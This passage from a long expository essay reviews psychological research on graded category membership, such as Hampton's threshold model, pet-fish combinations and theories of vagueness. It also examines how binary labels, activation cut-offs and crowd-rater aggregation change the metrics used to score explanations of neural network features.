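An item a quarter of the way from L to H gets 1/8, and one halfway gets 1/2. With this curve, a penguin can be fully a bird without any separate process for membership. Only 30 people made the decisions, which is too few to distinguish the two curves at the ends.

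### Where the curve goes wrong

If a single similarity determined both typicality and membership, no item could be more typical than another yet less likely to be a member. Whales among fish and tomatoes among fruit are exceptions. To find out why, Hampton used judgements from the 20 people who had decided which items were clear members and which were only technically members. They had also marked items that were unfamiliar, or that were really a part or an associated property, as fever is of a disease. These judgements helped predict membership even after accounting for typicality. Together with typicality, they explained 81% of the variation among the disputed items, though some reliable variation remained unexplained.

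The reasons differed between kinds of category. For animals, technical knowledge influenced membership more than typicality. For artefacts it had no detectable influence, but competition from other categories did. A hammer has everything a weapon needs, but people may refuse to call it one because they think of it as a tool. People's technical knowledge was also unreliable. Some called sharks, stingrays and seahorses fish "only technically", while others said that technically they weren't fish. Perhaps they believed that biology has a rule for what counts as a fish, but didn't know what it was.

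Hampton can account for the whale by supposing that people give appearance more weight when they rate typicality than when they decide on membership. The psychologist Lance Rips objects that a model whose weights can change between tasks will fit any data. His objection seems right unless something independent fixes the weights, so the good fit is better evidence that the threshold model describes many everyday categories than that similarity determines membership.

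Rips also ran an experiment in which he asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Most (69%) found it more similar to a quarter, but 63% thought it more likely to be a pizza. Hampton replies that coins vary so little in size that the threshold for counting as a quarter may be higher. Other researchers found this difference between similarity and category judgments only when people were thinking aloud.

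Also, even a perfect fit of the curve would not show that membership is a matter of degree, because M is measured as the chance of saying "yes", and in the model each decision is either yes or no. Hampton warns against inferring "chess is a sport to degree 0.6" from "60% of people call chess a sport", because the 60% figure may come from a group of people with firm and opposite views.

Better evidence for degrees of membership comes from people who didn't have to answer yes or no. In a study that Hampton presented in 2004, people could class borderline items as "intermediate" and then explain why. Their reasons were split evenly among ignorance, ambiguous words, and not knowing whether a broad or a narrow sense was meant. They cited ignorance mostly for biological categories. So at least some people consider an item only partly in a category and don't attribute this to missing facts.

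### Pet fish and sports which are games

Graded membership causes problems when concepts are combined. In fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. For "A and B", Zadeh proposed either taking the smaller of the two degrees or multiplying them. Under either rule, nothing can belong to the combination to a higher degree than it belongs to each part.

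Osherson and Smith's counterexample is the guppy, which is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish but a good example of a pet fish. This example concerns typicality, but Hampton's experiments in *The combination of prototype concepts* show that membership often behaves in a similar way. People would call chess a game but not a sport, and later accept it as "a sport which is a game". All seven pairs of categories in the experiments gave similar results. In Hampton's 2024 paper, 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82% of a different group agreed that it is "a machine that is also a vehicle".

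Membership in the combination was usually close to the geometric mean of the two separate values (the square root of their product). Suppose an activity is a game to degree 0.9 and a sport to degree 0.4. For "a sport which is a game", the smaller-value rule gives 0.4 and the product rule gives 0.36, but the geometric mean is 0.6.

Hampton explains this by proposing that people merge the two concepts' properties into a new prototype and drop properties that conflict. Pets are typically furry and live at home, while fish are typically scaly and live in the wild. The prototype for "pet fish" is scaly and lives at home, so a guppy matches it better than it matches either original prototype. Similarly, "sport" may lose some of its usual properties when people combine it with "game", which lets chess fit the combined concept.

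Osherson and Smith thought that such results would cast doubt on prototypes as a theory of concepts. They preferred to explain typicality by prototypes and membership by a core of defining features, so that the members of "A and B" would be exactly the things that belong to both A and B. This now looks doubtful as a description of what people do, because their membership answers break that rule. But a defender of cores can reply that the answers are mistakes. Someone who denies that chess is a sport and then calls it "a sport which is a game" is being inconsistent, and the answers don't become correct because a theory predicts them.

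The geometric mean doesn't give a general formula either. Categories that hardly overlap, such as pets and fish, are more prone to the guppy effect than sports and games are, and being a sport affects the combined judgement more than being a game does. Many explanations of machine features are phrases rather than single words. Researchers can't safely calculate human labels for such a phrase from labels for its parts, so they would have to collect them separately.

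### The correct label for a borderline item

If 60% of people call chess a sport, what should the entry for chess be in a concept vector for "sport"? Philosophers of vagueness give three different answers.

Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't locate. On this view, whether a man of 1.70 metres is tall has an exact answer even if nobody knows it, just as whether he is above the average height for 30-year-old men does. The correct entry for chess is 1 or 0, and the 60% only reflects our ignorance. One experiment offers some support: people left a similar gap between the heights they would call "tall" and "not tall" as between those they would call "above average" and "below average". Hampton considers this weak evidence and asks how the word "tall" could have become attached to one exact height. If Scots and New Zealanders use the word differently,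 either one nation is systematically wrong or each has its own boundary. But if each nation can have its own boundary, it is hard to see why each speaker shouldn't have one too.

Kamp and Partee rely on supervaluation, the theory that a statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. Some acceptable boundaries for "sport" include chess and others leave it out, so "chess is a sport" is neither true nor false, and neither 1 nor 0 is correct. "Chess is a sport or it isn't" is still true, because it holds wherever we draw the boundary. Kamp and Partee also allow a degree of membership, which is the share of acceptable boundaries that include the item. If the boundary for "tall" could lie anywhere from 170 to 180 centimetres, a man of 172 centimetres is tall to degree 0.2.

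Unlike heights, sports and fruit don't come in an order. Hampton argues that Kamp and Partee would need similarity to explain why more boundaries should include tomatoes than olives, yet they had set similarity aside as a matter of typicality. Supervaluation also assumes that the zone of unclear cases has edges. In a 2012 test that Hampton reports, people were no more consistent in separating clear cases from unclear ones than in separating members from non-members. With general-knowledge statements, however, people did become more consistent when they could mark which answers they were sure of.

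On the third theory, truth itself comes in degrees, and the correct entry for chess is a number between 0 and 1. This theory suits graded labels best, but it gives awkward results for sentences joined by "and", which take the smaller of their parts' values. If "chess is a sport" is true to degree 0.5, so is "chess is not a sport", and therefore "chess is a sport and not a sport" is also half true. Similarly, if John and James are equally tall and each counts as tall to degree 0.5, "John is tall and James is not" is half true, when it ought to be plainly false.

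Hampton suggests avoiding this by fixing the person and the occasion. The threshold for being a sport is then in one place and chess is on one side of it, so "chess is both a sport and not a sport" is false every time. Degrees of membership appear only across people and occasions. Hampton adds that people can mean something sensible by the sentence, for instance that a world championship is a sport and a game with one's children is not.

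Someone who accepts degrees of membership still has to say which number is correct. Osherson and Smith ask what could justify a membership of 0.85 over one of 0.91. Hampton replies that the same question about temperature would have seemed just as unanswerable before thermometers, and that a theory of how people judge similarity may one day supply a scale. Until then, Hampton thinks it may be reasonable to use the share of people who say "yes", on the grounds that our sense of how well a word fits depends largely on how we expect other speakers to use it. On that view, 0.6 is a defensible value for chess, but it measures agreement about the word "sport", and another number could be correct for a different community of speakers.

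## What happens to a feature's score when a graded concept is cut into yes and no?

Researchers who score explanations usually use yes-or-no labels rather than graded ones such as 0.6 for chess, and many also binarise the feature's activations. Each cut discards information and can greatly affect the score.

### Two features and eight items

The numbers in this table are invented. The second column gives the share of people who say an item is furniture, and the third gives the label by majority vote.

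| Item | Share saying "yes" | Majority label | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Table | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Bookcase | 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Lamp | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Rug | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Clock | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cucumber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of labels changes which feature "furniture" explains better. Against the majority labels, B has the higher Pearson correlation, at 1.00 compared with 0.85 for A. Against the shares, A has the higher correlation, at 0.98 compared with 0.91 for B.

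The lamp and the rug cause much of the difference. People are almost equally divided about both, and A responds to them similarly, with 5 and 4. But the majority vote gives the lamp the same label as the chair and the rug the same label as the cucumber, so A's similar responses lower its score. B's response drops from 10 to 0 between the lamp and the rug, where the majority vote changes, so it matches the majority labels perfectly but is too abrupt to match the shares.

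Researchers more often compare several explanations of one feature than several features under one explanation, and binarisation can also change which explanation they choose. Suppose everyone agrees that the chair, the table and the bookcase are "large furniture" and that the other five items are not. Feature A correlates with these labels at 0.87 and with the majority labels for "furniture" at 0.85, so a researcher with only yes-or-no labels would call A a detector of large furniture. But A correlates at 0.98 with the share of people who call each item furniture, so a researcher who had those shares would choose "furniture" instead.

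The example exaggerates the effect because people disagree about half of its items, whereas most test sets consist largely of clear non-members. If we add 92 more items like the cucumber, to which neither feature responds, A scores 0.92 and B scores 1.00 against the majority labels, while A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.95 against the shares. The order still reverses, but the gaps are small enough that noise in real data could hide them.

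B is more useful for finding out which items most people would call furniture, while A is more useful for finding out how far people agree, so the reversal does not show that the shares are the better labels.

Metrics such as intersection over union (IoU) also depend on where the activations are cut. Against the majority labels, A's IoU is 0.50 if its top two items count as active, 1.00 if its top four do, and 0.67 if its top six do. We could also have cut the shares elsewhere, and the next table shows A's IoU for each combination of cuts.

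| Items counted as active | "Furniture" if everyone says yes | "Furniture" if most say yes | "Furniture" if anyone says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top four | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Top six | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Feature A ranks the items in the same order as the raters do, so its score in this table depends only on how many items each cut-off selects. It gets an IoU of 1 whenever the two numbers are equal. When a feature has a low IoU, the explanation may be wrong, or the researcher may have cut two well-matched lists in different places.

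### Which metrics notice wrong labels?

Pearson correlation and IoU react differently to a cut, and researchers have used many other metrics. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them by deliberately damaging the labels. In the missing-labels test, they changed each 1 in a feature's correct concept vector to a 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the extra-labels test, they changed random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s had roughly doubled. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog neuron.

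A reliable metric should give the damaged vector a lower score in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues put all the metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted only falls of more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of features, both in simulations of features that match a concept perfectly and on average across eight sets of real features. The real features came from image classifiers and two versions of the language model GPT-2.

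Five metrics passed:

- Pearson correlation.
- Cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without first subtracting each list's average.
- IoU.
- The F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision and always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall as the cut-off for the concept values moves through its whole range.

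Adding labels never lowered recall. Removing labels lowered precision for only 46% of the real features, about what we'd expect if the changes were random. These two failures follow from the definitions, but most of the others happen because the concepts are rare.

Suppose that 10 pictures in a test set of 10,000 show a harp, and a feature is active on exactly those 10. If we delete five of the harp labels, accuracy, the share of pictures on which the feature and the labels agree, falls only from 1 to 0.9995. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because it leaves out the thousands of pictures with neither a harp label nor a response, and Pearson correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71. If we instead add ten extra labels, accuracy is still 0.999, while IoU and Pearson correlation again fall to 0.5 and about 0.71. When a concept applied to more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall passed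 the extra-labels test. A metric that fails on rare concepts is a bad choice for SAE latents.

How researchers sample inputs also matters. Pearson correlation passed when calculated over a whole test set, but when half the sample came from the feature's highest activations and half was random, the score fell for only 60% of real features in the extra-labels test. OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons used this kind of sampling, so its scores may be too high for broad explanations.

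IoU also passes only with a qualification, because removing half the labels lowered it for just 57% of the output neurons in one scene-classification network. A strict cut-off for activations might explain this. When very few inputs count as active, IoU behaves much like precision and barely changes when labels are missing. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 100 labelled inputs and nowhere else, so its IoU is 0.10. If we delete half the labels at random, we'd expect 5 active inputs among the 50 still labelled, which gives an IoU of 5/55, or 0.09. If 6 active inputs happen to keep their labels instead, the IoU rises to 0.11.

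Oikarinen and colleagues then compared the metrics on features whose correct label is known, such as the output neuron that a classifier uses for one class. They scored every pairing of a feature with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. A metric gets 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0 if it does no better than guessing. Averaged over ten set-ups, Pearson correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81. Metrics that use the full range of activations generally did somewhat better. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because a cut discards information and no single cut-off suits every neuron. Cosine similarity is still a risky choice, because adding 1 to every activation in one network reduced its result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the other metrics unchanged.

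Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists, got 0.09. This low score has more to do with the test sets than with how well the measure suits graded concepts, where order is what we care about. Nearly all the inputs lack any given concept, and the feature's tiny fluctuations on these inputs dominate the ranking. On the eight furniture items, the Spearman correlation between A and the shares is 0.99. It could still be a sensible way to compare typicality orderings within a category, though not to find the right label among thousands of irrelevant inputs.

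These results don't show which metric works best for graded concepts. Both label tests used only yes-or-no labels. Oikarinen and colleagues got very similar results when they replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower categories, but those categories also had yes-or-no labels. In the comparison on known features, three of the ten set-ups used graded labels produced by an image-text model. But the features in those set-ups were output neurons of classifiers trained on yes-or-no classes, so we expect them to look more like B than A.

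A third test could start with a correct vector of shares and damage it by rounding them to majority labels. For feature A, Pearson correlation would fall from 0.98 to 0.85. IoU and the F1-score could not fall, because in this framework they already round the labels at one half, so two of the five metrics that passed the earlier tests would fail this one. AUPRC would fall or stay the same depending on where we cut the activations. To run this test on real networks, researchers would need features that are known to follow the shares, perhaps from a network trained to predict them.

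### One neuron, "car" or "ocean"

The choice of metric can give a real neuron an entirely different label. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a method that needs no cut-off for activations. It labels a neuron with the concept that has the highest AUC, which is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

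Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection, which uses IoU. For neuron 205 in a network trained to recognise scenes, the best-matching concept is "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC. The IoU for "ocean" is exactly 0, although ocean scenes are among the pictures that activate the neuron most.

Both can be true because Network Dissection counts only the regions with the highest activations, whereas INVERT averages the activation over the whole picture. An ocean scene might produce a moderate response almost everywhere without reaching the cut-off, which would give it a high average and no overlap. Binarisation would then be hiding a graded response. However, the methods differ in two ways, so we can't be sure that the cut-off is responsible.

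The two metrics also disagree on other neurons. In the same layer, labels chosen using IoU have an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while labels chosen using AUC have an average IoU of 0.0007. Bykov and colleagues also scored every concept for each neuron with both metrics. In four layers of two networks, the average correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, even after they left out concepts with an IoU of 0.

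They regard "ocean" as the better label, but the version of AUC that INVERT uses fails on missing labels in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, so it tends to favour concepts that are too narrow. Bykov and colleagues also noticed that INVERT usually picks a single small class when unconstrained, so they set a minimum size for the concept. For one neuron, raising the minimum changed the explanation from three kinds of large vehicle, with an AUC of 0.96, to public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. It's hard to say which of these is the neuron's concept, since a broader explanation covers more of what the neuron responds to but separates the inputs less cleanly.

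Tests on neurons with known labels are also inconclusive. When Bykov and colleagues matched the output neurons of three image classifiers to their classes, INVERT was right for 73% to 87% of the neurons, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. But when Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics, IoU scored slightly higher than INVERT's metric, at 0.81 against 0.76. Bykov and colleagues ran Network Dissection with its standard settings and rough masks made from bounding boxes, while Oikarinen and colleagues labelled whole inputs and tuned the cut-off on a small sample of neurons. IoU may do badly mainly when the cut-off is a poor fit.

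AUC still treats the concept as yes or no. Bykov and colleagues define a concept as a function whose value is either 0 or 1. On the furniture items with majority labels, A and B both have an AUC of 1, because each responds more to every item labelled furniture than to any item that isn't. AUC therefore can't distinguish a graded feature from an all-or-none one.

### Explaining a feature as a weighted sum

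Researchers can also change the form of the explanation instead of the metric. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) first tested whether a neuron's highest activations are the ones that matter. They set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each picture. On average, the 0.2% of pictures that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each strongly activating picture matters more than other pictures do, but an explanation based only on those pictures leaves out most of what a neuron does.

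Their remedy describes a neuron by several concepts, each with a weight. The predicted activation for an input x is

s(x) = w₁·P(c₁|x) + w₂·P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely concept c is to be present in x. They find the weights as follows:

1. Fill in P for every picture and every candidate concept, either from a dataset's existing labels or with SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits a picture.
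2. Fit weights that predict the neuron's activations on 70% of the pictures, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Starting from the concepts with the largest weights, add one at a time and refit. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation on a separate set of pictures by more than 0.02.
4. Predict the activations on new pictures and correlate the predictions with the real activations. This is the simulation score.

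We can try a weighted sum on feature A using only yes-or-no labels. The majority labels for "furniture" alone gave a correlation of 0.85. We then add a second concept, "found in a living room", which applies to the first six items. The best prediction is 0.5, plus 3 if the item is found in a living room, plus 4.25 if it is furniture. This gives 7.75 for the chair, 3.5 for the rug and 0.5 for the cucumber, and the correlation rises to 0.91. So a weighted sum of yes-or-no labels recovers some of A's gradation.

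That helps with prediction but makes the result harder to interpret. The single graded concept "furniture" predicts A even better, at 0.98. Without the shares, though, the weighted sum would suggest that A combines two sharp concepts, and a researcher couldn't tell from the score that a single graded concept fits better. A good linear explanation is therefore no evidence that the feature has several parts.

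For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, the average simulation score was 0.38 with SigLIP and 0.29 with existing labels. Network Dissection scored 0.12, and CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that uses an image-text model to pick one phrase, scored 0.19. Across five networks, the averages with SigLIP ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. The improvement is clear, but even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced real activations with predicted ones inside the network. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the average scores 0, their explanations scored 0.07 and the older methods at most about 0.02.

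Two things besides gradation could explain the advantage. The first is length. Linear explanations for ResNet-50 average between four and five concepts, while the older methods give one phrase. Length probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, because in another network the explanations averaged fewer than two concepts and still scored 0.35, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. The second is that the model that simulated the neurons was a larger model from the same family as the one that helped write the explanations. When Oikarinen and Weng used a simulator from a different family, the score for ResNet-50 dropped from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

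### Separate explanations for separate ranges

A weighted sum gives one rule for all of a feature's activations. The alternative is to divide the activations into ranges and explain each range separately. This builds on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which describes neurons by logical formulas, such as "cat OR dog", instead of single concepts. Those formulas cover only the highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) found that moving the usual cut-off, the top 0.5%, changes which kinds of label fit best. A network might therefore look impossible to interpret at one cut-off and quite understandable at another.

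Their method first groups all of a neuron's non-zero activations by size, usually into five clusters. For each cluster, it marks the regions of the pictures where the activation lies between the cluster's lowest and highest values. It then searches formulas that join up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, looking for the one whose labelled regions have the highest IoU with the marked regions. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search keeps only the most promising ones at each length.

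For feature A, this method might give "chair OR table OR bookcase" for the top range and "lamp OR rug OR clock" for the middle. The middle formula would be accurate and would show a researcher that A responds to these items. But it could not express that they are furniture to a lesser degree, because every concept in a formula either applies or doesn't. The formulas also combine concepts by strict logic, which people often don't do, as the pet fish example showed.

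Scores from different activation ranges are hard to compare. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin report the average IoU for each of five ranges in 512 neurons of a scene classifier, using masks drawn by people. The average falls steadily from 0.22 for the lowest activations to 0.07 for the highest. This does not necessarily mean that the weakest activations are the best explained, because La Rosa and Gilpin also note that the lowest range often gets a default label such as "building", which the search returns when no label really fits.

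The size of the regions probably explains this. If an active region and a concept each cover a fraction p of the pixels independently, their expected IoU is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 40% but only 0.0025 when p is 0.5%. An IoU of 0.07 for rare, strong activations can therefore be much better evidence of a match than 0.22 for common, weak ones. La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several other measures alongside IoU, including the share of a range's activations that fall inside the labelled regions. They also note that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

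Clustered explanations can also be scored by simulation, where the prediction for a picture is the midpoint of the range whose formula applies to it. For ResNet-50 neurons in the same layer as before, the average correlation is 0.15 with five ranges of three concepts each and 0.10 with five ranges of one concept each. A single three-concept formula for the top activations scores 0.14, so dividing the activations into ranges adds very little here. Linear explanations score much higher, at 0.38, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because they are fitted to predict a neuron's average activation over a picture, while the clustered method looks for regions that overlap. Oikarinen and Weng add that fifteen interacting concepts are hard for a person to understand, which seems right, although they are defending a rival method.

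Both remedies reveal behaviour that a single cut-off hides. One ResNet-50 neuron described by Oikarinen and Weng responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs. Methods that use only the top activations miss the dogs. Another neuron responds to birds across its whole activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths. The bird neuron could be giving a graded response to one category, but the snow neuron clearly isn't, because a dog isn't even a poor example of snow. A weak activation may therefore come from a poor example of the named concept or a good example of an unrelated one. Neither remedy distinguishes the two by itself, and a researcher would also need to know how people grade the items.

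Oikarinen and Weng adjusted SigLIP's output, which runs from 0 to 1, to match yes-or-no labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A value of 0.6 for "furniture" therefore estimates the chance that a picture carries the label, not how well the object fits the concept. It may be 0.6 because the picture shows a lamp, which is a borderline case of furniture, or because it shows a chair half hidden behind a door.

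## When raters disagree, is it error or part of the concept?

If two of three crowd workers say that a picture of a lamp shows furniture, the third may have answered carelessly, or the lamp may be a borderline case. A researcher who wants one number for the concept vector has to decide what to do with the dissenting answer. One large crowd study of neuron explanations treats it as a mistake, but much recent research on data labelling would keep it.

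### A crowd study of 200 neurons

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared five methods of explaining neurons in *Beyond Top Activations*. They picked 100 neurons at random from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B-16. Each method gave every neuron one short explanation, which made 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs to check.

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All were in the US and had at least 10,000 approved tasks. In each task, they saw an explanation with 15 pictures and selected the pictures that showed the concept. A task paid $0.05 and took about 15 seconds, or one second per picture.

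Labelling all 50,000 pictures in the test set would have cost about $600 per pair, so three raters judged only 180 pictures per pair, for $2.16. A random 180 would contain few or no examples of a rare concept, so the researchers used the image-text model SigLIP to estimate where the concept was present. They favoured pictures where both the activation and the estimate were far from average, since these contribute most to a Pearson correlation. To keep this from distorting the result, they counted a picture a tenth as much if it was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw.

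The average correlations were low. Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, scored highest, at 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.25 on ViT-B-16. MAIA and DnD, two methods that use language models to write the text, scored between 0.09 and 0.13. Some individual neurons scored much higher. One in ViT-B-16, which seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats, scored above 0.5.

Wrong labels would produce low scores, as would poor explanations. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 pictures and a neuron is active on exactly those 50. The researchers estimate that a worker's answer is wrong about 23% of the time, so a majority vote of three such workers is wrong about 13% of the time. The votes would correctly label about 43 pictures as containing the concept and wrongly label some 6,700 others, and this perfect neuron would score about 0.07. This is a worst case because it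 assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every picture, whereas few people would tick "harp" for a picture of a dog.

### How far the raters agreed

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer, averaged over pictures. Pₑ is the share who would agree if everyone answered at random, with "yes" and "no" as common as they are overall. If 20% of the answers are "yes", Pₑ is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and 76% agreement gives a kappa of 0.25. If half the answers are "yes", the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.52. Kappas from studies with different shares of "yes" answers are therefore only roughly comparable.

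In the main study, kappa was 0.19 for ViT-B-16 and 0.27 for ResNet-50. It was 0.40 in a validation study, in which nine workers judged each of 600 pictures for ten neurons and ImageNet labels served as the right answers. When three of the authors rated samples for the same ten neurons, kappa was 0.77.

The rise in agreement from 0.40 to 0.77 is good evidence that much of the crowd's disagreement came from haste or lack of knowledge. It is weak evidence of how common borderline cases are, because the researchers had chosen ImageNet classes that seemed fairly unambiguous, and three colleagues may share conventions that other careful people don't. The researchers attributed the disagreement in the main study partly to poor answers and partly to ambiguity in the task and bad explanations. For example, MAIA sometimes produced the explanation "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything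 a rater could look for in a picture.

### Votes as evidence of a hidden yes or no

To combine the answers, the researchers assume that the concept is either present or absent in each picture and that each rater independently gets this wrong 23% of the time. They start from a prior, the probability of presence before anyone has voted, and update it by Bayes' rule. With a prior of 5%, the calculation comes to:

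odds of presence = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.77 / 0.23)^(number of "yes" − number of "no")

Each "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same factor. The entry in the concept vector is the resulting probability. The third column below gives this probability for several votes, and the last column is for a variant of the method.

| "Yes" answers | Share | Label with a fixed 23% error rate | Label with a separate error rate per picture |
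|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 12 of 18 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 9 of 18 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the middle three rows, two thirds of the raters say "yes", yet the label rises from 0.15 to 0.99 as the number of raters grows. This is sensible if there is a hidden fact, because twelve votes against six are much better evidence of it than two against one. But if people really are split two to one over whether a lamp is furniture, asking more of them should make us surer of the split, but the formula instead makes us surer that the lamp is furniture. As raters are added, the label approaches 1 if more than half say "yes" and 0 if fewer than half do, while an exact tie stays at 0.05. The method's labels therefore approach the majority labels, which put features that track the share of "yes" votes at a disadvantage.

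The validation ratings suggest that the assumptions are too simple. If mistakes were independent and equally common on every picture and for both answers, kappa could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, but the workers reached 0.40. If the 23% estimate holds for those ratings, either the workers made more mistakes on some pictures than on others, or they missed a concept more often than they saw one that wasn't there.

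The researchers also tried giving each combination of picture and concept its own error rate, drawn from a distribution that still averages 23%. The results were similar but slightly worse. They aren't sure why, and suggest that even nine ratings per picture may be too few to estimate a separate rate. With this variant, a two-thirds split among raters no longer leads to a near-certain label.

reckoning, its label settles near 0.15 however many people vote. That number still describes a hidden fact, though: the lamp is probably not furniture, and the picture is a hard one. It doesn't record that most people said "yes".

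Aggregation changes the scores a good deal. The researchers also tried a prior that differs from picture to picture, using SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present. These are the average correlations for ViT-B-16:

| Method | Majority vote | Bayesian, 5% prior | Bayesian, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| DnD | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
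| INVERT | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The researchers call the order of the methods quite consistent, and Linear Explanations come first in every column, as they do for ResNet-50. The rest of the order is less stable, with MAIA moving from last place to third under the SigLIP prior. On ViT-B-16, the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect is significant with the SigLIP prior (p = 0.004) but not with the 5% prior (p = 0.43). The SigLIP prior may favour Linear Explanations, because a SigLIP model also helped to write them.

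### Keeping the disagreement as data

The simplest alternative is to use the share of "yes" answers as a soft label. CIFAR-10H, an early example published in 2019 by Peterson and colleagues, is a dataset that keeps the spread of people's answers for each picture instead of only the most common one. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* argues for this with two comments that get the same plurality label, although raters lean towards "toxic" much more clearly for one than for the other.

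Soft labels also include careless answers. If every rater accidentally gives the opposite of their intended answer 23% of the time, the share who call an item furniture will be about 0.77 for a chair that they all consider furniture, and 0.23 for a cucumber. As long as these slips are equally common on all items, the expected share is 0.23 plus 0.54 times the true share. This linear change doesn't affect Pearson correlation, so with many raters per item, careless answers would barely affect how features compare.

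Few studies have many raters per item. With three raters, the share who say yes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and an item that splits people 60 to 40 will get three identical answers 28% of the time. Google Research describes this as a choice between breadth (more items) and depth (more raters per item). The $2.16 that paid for 180 pictures with three raters each would also pay for 27 pictures with 20 raters each. The second option is better for measuring how people grade a category but much worse for finding out what else a neuron responds to.

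Researchers who study language data call lasting differences between raters "human label variation". *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as different labels given for valid reasons, and an error as a label given for an invalid reason. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and they explained each label. Two months later, they judged whether each label and its explanation made sense together, without knowing who had written them. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it rejected it at this stage.

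Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to separate several sources of disagreement: items that are hard for everyone, stable differences between annotators, and slips that vary from one occasion to the next. They also allow for annotators who interpret the same item differently. In their models, a typical annotator departs from the consensus on a typical item about 18% of the time but later rejects their own label only about 7% of the time. This suggests that many minority answers are considered judgments rather than slips. The odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times as high for items classed as ambiguous, though this is partly circular because the classification came from the annotations.

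Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth. They model the chance that one annotator accepts another's label and split the variance in that chance by source. A single truth is a reasonable assumption if most of the variance comes from the items, but each person may have their own truth if most of it comes from annotators and particular pairs of annotators. They conclude that this task is closer to the second case.

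The numbers look more mixed to an outsider. The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for the person judging, 0.23 for particular pairs, and 0.02 for the person who wrote the label. Only the judge component was larger than the item component, and it reflects how strict each of just four judges was. Chew and colleagues say that consistent agreement between certain raters doesn't prove that several truths exist, since two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) likewise finds that annotators differ in which labels they favour and whom they agree with, so some of the pattern in their disagreement seems to come from the people rather than the items.

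*NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) describes a Bayesian model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy answers while keeping systematic disagreement. On synthetic data, the model recovered the correct labels better than traditional aggregation. It seems well suited to cooks and botanists who disagree about tomatoes. It would help less with bookends, where the same person may answer differently from one month to the next, because nothing in the rater's background explains the change.

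### Letting raters choose both answers

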